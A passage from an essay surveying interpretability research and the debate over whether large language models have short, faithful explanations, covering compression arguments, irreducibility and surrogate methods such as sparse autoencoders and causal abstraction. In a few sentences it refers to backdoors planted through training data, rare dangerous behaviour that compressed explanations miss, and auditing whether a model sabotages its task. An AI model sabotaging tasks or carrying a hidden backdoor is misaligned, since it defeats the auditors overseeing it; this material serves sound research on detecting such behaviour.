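Two years after helping to test neuroscientists' methods on the 6502 chip, Kording took up this question with Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). The paper starts from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand what those lines do. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

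Tic-tac-toe and Go illustrate the difference. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short set of rules for perfect play, although people have long tried to write one. Its useful rules have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

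For example, suppose two games each have a million useful rules. In the first game, the best rule is worth 1 point, the next 1/4, the next 1/9 and so on. In the second, the rules are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The ten best rules provide 94 per cent of the total value in the first game but only 20 per cent in the second.

Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable networks to be even harder to compress than ones that play Go, because the world is full of peculiarities. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could work out these facts from general principles, and people know similar things about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters,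 and people could not make sense of even the shrunken networks.

They therefore advise researchers to study what can be described briefly, such as a network's architecture, learning rule and training objective. Similarly, they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

This is good advice for building or changing networks, but it doesn't provide a short description of a trained language model. The training script for modular addition was nearly a complete description only because it generated its own questions. A language model's script also needs the training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters, which take up about 32 gigabytes, and about 7 terabytes of training text. The script and the text together are over 200 times as long as the weights. The script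 alone is also the same for a normal model and for one with a backdoor that somebody put into its training data.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a compact language for describing trained networks. To pass the demanding test they suggest, people would have to use the language to write a powerful image classifier or Go program directly, without training it. ARC did something like this when it built networks by hand to find the second-largest number in a list, but that is a far simpler task.

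### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott made a similar argument about current models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, living things and human minds, which all have huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers probably can't spell out a model's reasoning step by step either, and should start from patterns across many neurons. But meteorology also shows that a system too complicated to follow part by part can still have useful descriptions at a higher level.

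Their argument about size is stronger. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. If such an explanation were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

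The size of the weights file exaggerates the gap somewhat. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, although each parameter often takes up 16 bits. At that rate, a model with a terabyte of 16-bit weights could memorise about 225 gigabytes, still over 200 million times the length of the paragraph. A more serious weakness is the assumption that an explanation has to fit in a paragraph. Doctors can look up the part of a medical textbook they need without keeping the whole book in mind.

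Hinton's remark shows that people hadn't found simple rules, but such rules may still exist. This matters because the sceptics want machines to search much further than people can. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Hinton and argues that the valuable part of a model is the part nobody can explain. It supports this by comparing LLMs with expert systems, which are programs that follow explicit rules. The comparison has the same weakness, because expert systems contained only the rules that people had managed to write down.

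*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes the argument about size more precise by proving that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would itself be a short program for the model, so the model would not be complex. But the differences can be arbitrarily rare, so an explanation that is wrong once in a billion inputs would be consistent with the theorem.

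In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang prove that four things cannot all be true at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

model's surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer, given the question

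where everything is in bits. For example, if it takes 1,000 bits to specify the right answer and the model's surprise is only 100 bits, a completely faithful explanation of how the model answers this question needs about 900 bits.

This limit is weak for a single reply. A reply of 2,000 characters takes at most about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, to write out, so the inequality can't require an explanation longer than that. The limit becomes much stronger if we treat many questions as one long question. If a model reliably answers a million unrelated questions, and each answer takes ten bits to specify, a completely faithful explanation needs about 10 million bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use. Their proof doesn't cover explanations that are almost faithful.

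If an explanation is allowed some errors, it matters which cases it gets wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that compression loses rare cases, which are often where the risks are. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for explanations leads people to search for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

Judging explanations by description length can also favour those that leave out rare but dangerous behaviour, because it weighs errors by how often they happen, not by how much harm they do. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. Listing each such prompt as a correction takes about 20 bits, while a rule for predicting the misbehaviour might take 25 characters, or 200 bits. The shortest description will therefore leave out the rule until the data contain about ten such prompts. Researchers could add more dangerous prompts to the data,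 but only if they already knew which prompts were dangerous.

### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

Even a short description of a model might not help us predict its behaviour. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without working through the days in between, but an irreducible system has no such shortcut.

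Two simple rules show the difference. Both start with a row of white cells containing one black cell, and both set the colours in each new row from the row above. Under one rule, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. A formula gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row directly. Under the other, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, a cell whose upper-left neighbour is white is black if the cell above or the cell to the upper right is black. If the upper-left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only if those other two cells are both white. Wolfram conjectures that this rule has no real shortcut, so that finding the millionth row means working out nearly everything before it.

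Rule 30 takes only a sentence or two to describe but is hard to predict, so a system that is easy to compress isn't always easy to predict. Conversely, a long table of random answers has no short description, but anyone can look up an answer in one step. Even if the sceptics' search found a short description of a model, irreducibility could mean that they had to do as much computation as the model itself to learn anything from it.

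In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram connects the core phenomena of machine learning to irreducibility. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, he also argues that machine learning could no longer use the power of irreducible processes if we required it to be understandable. This would explain why training might produce models that nobody can predict, but it doesn't show that any particular language model is irreducible.

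The argument applies to a language model only if the model needs nearly all of its computation. This seems false when it predicts a single token. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied predicted text nearly as well with most of its expert neurons switched off. Gross and colleagues guaranteed most of their small networks' accuracy with far less calculation than running the networks on every input would take.

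The argument is more plausible for long replies, because a model generates one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps, and a small change near the beginning can affect everything after it. An AI agent also reacts to websites, people and other agents, so predicting what it will do means predicting them too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that explaining a model may not explain a complicated system built around it, especially one with several agents. Running such a system may well be the best way to predict exactly what it will do.

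The questions people care about would also have to depend on those exact details. We can't predict every move of a strong chess program without doing a similar amount of calculation, but we can predict that it will beat a beginner. An auditor likewise wants to know whether a model will sabotage its task, not every word it will write. A model's exact output could be irreducible while this question takes fairly little computation to answer, although nothing guarantees that it does.

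Shortcuts also vary in how much computation they save. A method that predicted a model's behaviour with a tenth of the computation would be very useful, even if nobody could do better. Where there is no useful shortcut, people can still test the model by running it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as situations become more adversarial.

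### Short explanations of single questions

Most of these arguments are about explaining everything a model does. An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to answer one question. Rao also proves that a local explanation, which covers only some of the inputs, can be significantly simpler than a global one and still accurate where it applies.

When a function has many inputs, a global explanation can be vastly more complex than a local one. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the output changes only gradually as the inputs change. We could describe the function by dividing each input's range into ten parts and recording one output for every combination. This takes 100 entries with two inputs and 10 billion with ten. If we only care about inputs within one combination, a single entry is enough. Rao shows that the complexity of a global explanation can grow exponentially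 with the number of inputs in this way. This is a worst case, and a function with more of a pattern, such as the sum of ten numbers, has a short description that holds for all inputs.

The length of an explanation also depends on how accurate it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a much shorter explanation than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people also have to choose how to measure precision, and this choice depends on their purpose.

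This is a good reply to anyone who says that a large model has no useful short explanations. Arora and colleagues' subject-verb circuit, with about a hundred neurons, is one such explanation, and it would be just as useful if the rest of the model were impossible to compress. But we have to know where a local explanation stops working. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involved in one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts performed worse.

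Some questions can't be narrowed to particular kinds of prompt. "Does this model ever help someone to build a weapon?" has a one-word answer, but that answer depends on every possible prompt. An auditor who has explained the model's behaviour on a thousand kinds of prompt still has to show that no other kind would change the answer.

### Do networks contain their own explanations?

Potts discusses the view that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless. He replies that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". They should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to explain.

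Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat a test exactly, which is impossible in biology. Lillicrap and Kording agree that understanding an image classifier must be far easier than understanding a brain. But this access only makes an explanation easier to find, not shorter, and the methods Jonas and Kording tested could not explain how the 6502 chip works even with complete access to it. People also design only a network's training procedure, not the algorithms it produces.

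Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Their reason is that networks generalise, meaning they do well on inputs they have never seen. A network can do this only by using regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. A network that generalises must therefore have learned something like the equation, and researchers can look for it.

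The ideal account of what a network learned has been called its ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer and its results match the network's outputs. For example, researchers found a real algorithm in networks that add numbers using periodic waves.

But a network's ability to generalise shows only that it is shorter than a list of all its answers. The network may already be the compressed description. The model with 8 billion parameters is over 200 times smaller than the text, but we can't infer from that whether its 32 gigabytes can be compressed further. A program that plays Go well generalises to positions nobody has played, yet Go is Lillicrap and Kording's main example of a game with no known short solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some of what a network has learned may be memorised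 answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

A short explanation could also use concepts that people can't understand. The paper calls these alien concepts and says that interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed if models rely heavily on them. The research depends on a conjecture that the paper calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form of the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that contains implicit explanations, and the strong form is that they can understand all of it. The paper doesn't argue that either form is true, but calls for a proof or refutation. Its hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations is therefore a good reason to look inside them, but not much evidence that the explanations will be short.

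### How much of a model is facts?

The most promising reply to the argument about size is that many of a model's parameters may store facts. A librarian can explain how a library works without reciting its books. In the same way, "the model looks up the year in a table" could explain how a model answers millions of questions, even if nobody could shorten the table. The full description would still be long, but the part people have to understand might be short.

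*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides a model's parameters into those for facts, for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language. The facts can't be compressed much. For example, recording the year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, even if we already know it was in the last 500 years or so.

Li tested this with 1,400 questions about facts, from well-known to very obscure. Among 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, larger models knew more, and size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores. Among models of the same size, newer ones scored higher by an estimated 0.0013 a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Li would have expected 0.0129 if facts had become as compressible as other abilities. On many standard tests, by contrast, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with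 70 billion.

In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. We would expect this if facts take up storage but need little computation. These results support the distinction between facts and procedures, although they don't show how many parameters each takes. A procedure that fits into fewer parameters also isn't necessarily easier to understand, and seven billion parameters are still far too many to read.

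Measurements of memorisation don't give the share either. Morris and colleagues separate what a model has memorised about its training data from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. A model that has learned to multiply, for example, can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without memorising it. Their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter measures how much a model can hold, and comes from models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits in an experiment with random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

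At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of its training text. It therefore has to learn general patterns to predict the rest. Morris and colleagues saw this in smaller models, which memorised real text until they were full and then began to replace specific details with reusable patterns. But we can't infer from a model's capacity for memorising how much of that capacity it uses for facts after ordinary training.

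In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate memorised text from general abilities inside a trained model. They divided weight matrices into components and estimated each one's curvature, which is roughly how sharply the loss rises when the component changes. Components that many inputs share have high average curvature, while a component that matters only for a particular memorised passage has low average curvature because changing it makes no difference to most text. They removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and measured how much of its original accuracy remained.

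| Task | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still reason well after it had lost most of its memorised passages, so reasoning and memorisation are at least partly separate. But the edit did not cleanly separate facts from procedures. The model still recalled most facts, especially common ones, but its accuracy on rarer relations, such as which company a chief executive runs, fell by as much as 78 per cent. Arithmetic, which is a procedure, suffered even more than factual recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may need narrowly specialised components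 to calculate precisely. If it needs such components, an explanation of its arithmetic would have to include many details that other tasks don't use.

Engineers can also build the separation into a model from the start. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a base model that handles common knowledge and reasoning, and a separate bank of parameters that holds rarer facts. Limited memory language models, which *Co-LMLM* (2026) develops further, move facts from the weights to an external store during training. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports a compact model that does well on mathematical problems after training on only 40 billion unique tokens, and suggests combining such models with a store of facts. People could inspect the facts in an external store directly, which would leave less of the model to explain. These designs show that the separation is possible, but not that existing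 models are organised this way.

Separating out the facts answers Lillicrap and Kording's example of balloons, but not their example of Go. A Go program needs no facts about the world, yet its skill has no known short description. ARC's 432-parameter network stores no such facts either, and ARC could not fully explain it. The procedures in a large model may have short rules that a search could find, as modular addition does, or they may be more like Go. In the game whose rules were worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a search that found the thousand best rules would capture only 52 per cent of the total value of all the rules, and even the best 100,000 would leave out 16 per cent.

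## What is a surrogate model, and when does it stand for the original?

The sceptics' fourth claim is that the short description of a model will be a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers study in place of the original. If a large model's procedures are like the rules of Go, any surrogate short enough to understand will leave out some of those procedures. The surrogate may still be good enough for many purposes, depending on what researchers fit it to and what they discard.

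| Surrogate | What researchers fit | What they fit it to | What they discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear model | One weight for each part of the input | The original's outputs on variations of one input | Interactions between parts, and all other inputs |
| Distilled model | A smaller network | The original's outputs on many inputs | How the original computes them |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of features | Activations at one point in the network | Whatever the features fail to rebuild |
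| Transcoder | A list of features | An MLP's outputs, given its inputs | The MLP's own neurons and weights |
| High-level causal model | A match between a few variables and parts of the network | The effects of swapping internal values | Everything those variables leave out |
| Weight decomposition | Simple pieces that add up to the weights | The weights, and the outputs with some pieces switched off | On each input, the pieces it doesn't need |

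### Copying the outputs

LIME, a method from 2016, explains one prediction at a time. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it, LIME makes small changes to the input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Suppose a model gives the review "not bad" a score of 0.6, where positive scores mean praise. Without "not" the score is −0.8, without "bad" it is −0.1, and without either word it is 0. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is

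score ≈ −0.375 + 0.65 × ("not" present) − 0.05 × ("bad" present)

This makes "not" look like praise and "bad" look almost irrelevant. In the original model, "not" reverses the effect of "bad", but the linear model has no term for two words acting together, so all four of its scores are off by 0.375. LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original input, which improves the fit for those versions and worsens it for the others. Sawant and Krejčí add that LIME can be misleading when inputs tend to occur together.

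A linear rule is very useful when the rule itself makes the decision. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) imagines a clinic that fast-tracks patients with chest pain if they score at least 2 points. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5 and a clear non-cardiac cause subtracts 1. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and 2.5 once a blood test finds raised troponin. Staff can see exactly what would change the decision. If instead a neural network made the decisions and the clinic only fitted this score to its outputs, raised troponin would still add a point but might not change the network's decision.

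Distillation trains a smaller model to give the same outputs as a large one across many inputs, rather than just one. Neuroscientists have used similar compression on networks that predict how cells in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images. The best of these networks have millions of parameters, and *Shrinking an AI Vision Model 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that a team from Carnegie Mellon and Cold Spring Harbor shrank one enough to work out what single cells were doing. A 1,000-fold reduction would still leave a trillion-parameter model with a billion parameters.

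A distilled model can match the original's outputs without working in the same way, just as the one-line rule for addition modulo 113 can. The distilled model can therefore be good for predicting the original's answers but poor for predicting the effects of editing the original.

### Copying activations and layers

A sparse autoencoder copies the activation vectors at one point inside the model. To test it, researchers replace each vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. But a feature that helps rebuild the activations may have little effect on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues warn that autoencoders may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. For example, if French and English texts produce different activations, a feature for French will improve the reconstruction even if no later layer uses the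 difference. They propose training the autoencoder to preserve the model's final output as well.

Even a perfect autoencoder does not explain the step from one layer to the next. Transcoders copy that step by predicting an MLP's output from its input, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one.

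Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to build replacement models, in which features take the place of all the MLP neurons. It then drew attribution graphs, which trace how features led to the model's output on a single prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors it applies to its vectors.
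2. Run the replacement model with those patterns and factors fixed.
3. At every layer and token, add whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the final output matches the original exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output, and remove the features that contribute little.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes every direct effect between features linear, so the contributions to a feature simply add up:

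contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

On a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They made this change in the original model, so the result is good evidence that the original uses Texas as an intermediate step.

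The corrections from step 3 appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, because nobody has worked out what produced them. Suppose a feature receives a total input of 10, of which 6 comes from other features, 1 from the words of the prompt and 3 from error nodes. The graph accounts for 70 per cent of that input, and an important step could lie in the other 30 per cent. The graph always gives the same output as the original model, because the error nodes make up any difference. Without these corrections, Anthropic's best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Anthropic also said the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

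A cross-layer transcoder is often far larger than the model it replaces. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes one that Goodfire trained for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features, 16 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 Small. If each feature has one list of input weights and a separate output vector for every layer it can write to, the transcoder has about 3.4 billion parameters, 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small. The graph for a single prompt is short, but this surrogate doesn't compress the model as a whole.

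Joining the graphs into a general account is difficult. Researchers can calculate the connection between any two features from their weights, as they can for two neurons. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that many of these connections go unused, because the two features were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some of them must overlap. A strong connection can therefore be an accident that has no use or even harms the model's predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections, and point out that even a perfect list of features would not remove them.

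### Swapping values between two inputs

Some surrogates are ordinary algorithms with a few named variables, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network really works like such an algorithm. Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts described the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It has five steps:

1. Write down the algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
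2. For each variable, choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold it.
3. Run the algorithm and the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
4. Run both on the base again, but give the variable, and the matching part of the network, the values they had on the source.
5. Check whether the algorithm and the network now give the same output.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps that agree, known as interchange intervention accuracy. For N pairs of a base b and a source s, a variable V and a network part Z, it is

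IIA = (1/N) × Σ [network(b, with Z from s) = algorithm(b, with V from s)]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not.

Suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the algorithm first computes V = x + y and then V + z. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). V is 9 on the source, so putting that value into the algorithm's run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. If neuron P in the network computes x + y and neuron Q computes z, copying P's value from the source into the base run also makes the network output 12. The two outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

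Now suppose P computes x and Q computes y + z. The network answers ordinary questions as before, but copying P's value from the source now gives 4 + 5 = 9, not 12. The two outputs agree only when y is the same in the base and the source. With random digits this happens one time in ten, so the accuracy is 10 per cent. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same answers to all ordinary questions. The 10 per cent score also shows why researchers need to know what accuracy to expect by chance.

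In a large model, a variable is unlikely to occupy one neuron as neatly as x + y does here, so researchers search for a direction across many neurons that behaves like the variable. In 2023, Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for the task of saying whether a price lies between two limits. An algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, matched the model well. The algorithm is a very short description of this one behaviour, but it leaves out how Alpaca reads the prices and everything else the model does.

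The flexibility of the match is also the method's main weakness. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can align practically any network with any algorithm if the match can be arbitrarily complicated. A sufficiently complicated match could recover the input from the activations and then run the algorithm itself. The score would be perfect even if the network didn't implement the algorithm. A high score is therefore good evidence only if the match is simple, such as a match to a single neuron or direction, and holds for inputs that the researchers didn't use to find it.

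### Splitting up the weights

Decomposing the weights stays closer to the original model because the pieces have to add up to the original's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced one such method, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes it as impractical because it needs so much computation and depends heavily on its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer version and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

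Their pieces are rank-one matrices. Each piece measures how far the input vector extends in one direction and outputs a fixed vector scaled by that amount. For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into (3a, b) is the sum of a piece that gives (3a, 0) and a piece that gives (0, b). On the input (0, 5), the first piece outputs (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the result. If the pieces don't add up exactly to the original matrix, the method keeps the difference as a remainder and trains it to be small.

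A second network learns to predict which pieces each token needs. The model should then give nearly the same output when researchers switch off the rest, partly or fully, in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues require this for every combination because two pieces can cancel out. If one adds (0, 3) and another subtracts (0, 3), removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both are therefore part of what the model computes. There are too many combinations to test, so training includes an adversary that searches for the ones that change the output most.

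The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which had a real role. Processing a token requires 205 of them on average. Most respond to a recognisable category of input, and unlike transcoders, they cover attention as well as the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their account of the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. They argue that such an edit is hard to plan with a transcoder, because its functions differ in form from the original model's and don't correspond to particular parameters.

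Some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming vector points along their direction or against it. The same complication arises with gated neurons that have one function when their activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

### How much of the original is lost?

Researchers often test a surrogate by inserting it into the model and measuring how much the loss rises. A popular summary of the result is called loss recovered:

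loss recovered = 1 − (loss with surrogate − original loss) / (loss with that part removed − original loss)

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that this makes surrogates look much better than they are. Removing a crucial part of the model can reduce it to guessing, which makes the denominator so large that almost anything scores over 90 per cent. The last improvements in loss are also the hardest to achieve, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq instead measured the loss of the original with the surrogate inserted, and asked how much training compute a model would need to match it. For sparse autoencoders at the time, the answer was usually between a tenth and a hundredth of the original's training compute, even with a single autoencoder at one layer.

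OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported the best result at the time. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder in one layer, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute. Leo Gao, who led that work, agreed with Bushnaq that compute is the better scale. Nanda also agreed, but warned that converting loss to compute is difficult because it requires knowing how loss falls as compute increases, and he still expected autoencoders to be useful.

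The 2026 work on weights gives more complete figures because Bushnaq and colleagues trained their model themselves and could look up when it had reached each loss. The table leaves out the remainder, which would make the first reconstruction exact if it were included.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
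| Unneeded pieces switched partly off at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The same surrogate can score very differently on the two scales. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so guessing at random would give a loss of about 10.8. If we take this as the loss of a ruined model, the surrogate in the last row recovers 96 per cent of the loss but only 8 per cent of the compute.

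Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8 to 27 per cent favourably with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, because they decomposed nearly the whole model rather than one layer. But their model is tiny next to GPT-4, and they caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. On the same small model, their method gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training, but this advantage disappeared when they matched the training objectives. The decomposition is also fragile. An adversary that took 20 steps to choose which unneeded pieces to switch off changed the output moderately, and with 160 steps the change was about 30 times as large. They don't think a decomposition has to survive every such attack, but this one is clearly missing something.

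Neurons also look worse on this scale. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9 per cent rise in loss after switching off weak neurons. The same rise would take the small model from 2.71 to 2.79, between the rows for 82 and 27 per cent of the compute. The models are too different for an exact conversion, but a rise in loss that looks modest as a percentage can undo a large part of training.

A surrogate that scores 10 per cent may have captured more than a tenth of the model's mechanisms. A model learns most of the common patterns in text during the first tenth of its training, and mostly rarer and harder ones after that. A surrogate with this score could therefore be excellent for studying grammar but would be a poor choice for studying rare behaviour.

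Making autoencoders larger may not be enough to close the gap. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* found that larger autoencoders do poorly on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Part of the error can't be predicted linearly from the activations, and this part seems to contain fewer features that a larger autoencoder could still learn. It also accounts for a proportional share of the rise in loss, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise.

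Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, kept the autoencoder fixed and made small adjustments to the language model's weights to suit it. This cut the loss in performance by 30 to 55 per cent, according to IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI. However, the model they explained was slightly different from the original.

A surrogate with a large error might still capture the information people need. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by comparing two ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts: classifiers that used autoencoder features, and a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the model's raw activations, trained on labelled examples. The probe did better, especially on kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. A probe can use everything in the activations, including what the autoencoder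 discards, so some of the information about harmful intent may have been in the error. The result contributed to the team's later change of strategy.

The evidence on steering is mixed. *Methodological disaster zone*, by an adviser to the researchers behind the AxBench benchmark, cites their paper reporting that even simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. It also cites a reply reporting that autoencoders can beat those baselines. These tests provide little evidence about how useful autoencoders are for discovering something nobody was looking for, because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect.

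### Several surrogates can fit the same model

If two surrogates match the original equally well but describe it differently, we can't tell from their scores which one is right. This happens with autoencoders of different sizes. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a series of autoencoders for GPT-2 with between 768 and nearly 100,000 features. The larger ones learned some features that resembled those in the smaller ones and some that were new.

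Leask and colleagues took this further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). Besides comparing autoencoders of different sizes, they trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many features split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. A small autoencoder might therefore represent Einstein as a combination of these parts, while a larger one has a separate feature for him. Neither is wrong, but they imply different numbers of concepts in the model. Leask and colleagues concluded that there may be no single correct list of features, and suggested choosing the size that suits the purpose.

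Circuits and algorithms have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logic problems so that they could search the possible explanations systematically. One problem was "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found several circuits in the same network that reproduced its behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the test of causal abstraction.

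A network with two neurons shows how one circuit can have more than one interpretation. For inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, it computes

P = max(0, A + B), Q = max(0, A + B − 1), output = P − 2Q

If both inputs are 1, P is 2, Q is 1 and the output is correctly 0. We could say that P counts the inputs that are 1 and that Q corrects the count when there are two. We could also say that P computes "A or B", that Q computes "A and B" and that the output is "or, but not and". Both accounts are correct for all four possible inputs, so someone who only wanted to predict the output could use either.

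Having several surrogates for one model matters much more when they agree on the inputs researchers have tested but disagree on others, because at least one of them must then be wrong. An auditor who has found one reassuring account of a model can't assume that every equally good account would be reassuring. Testing interventions as well as ordinary outputs rules out some candidates, as it did for the network that adds three digits, and so does using the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that a method has less freedom to find other weights that do the same job if its pieces must add up to the original weights. This requirement doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since many different sets of pieces can add up to the same matrix.

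### Studying the original or its substitute

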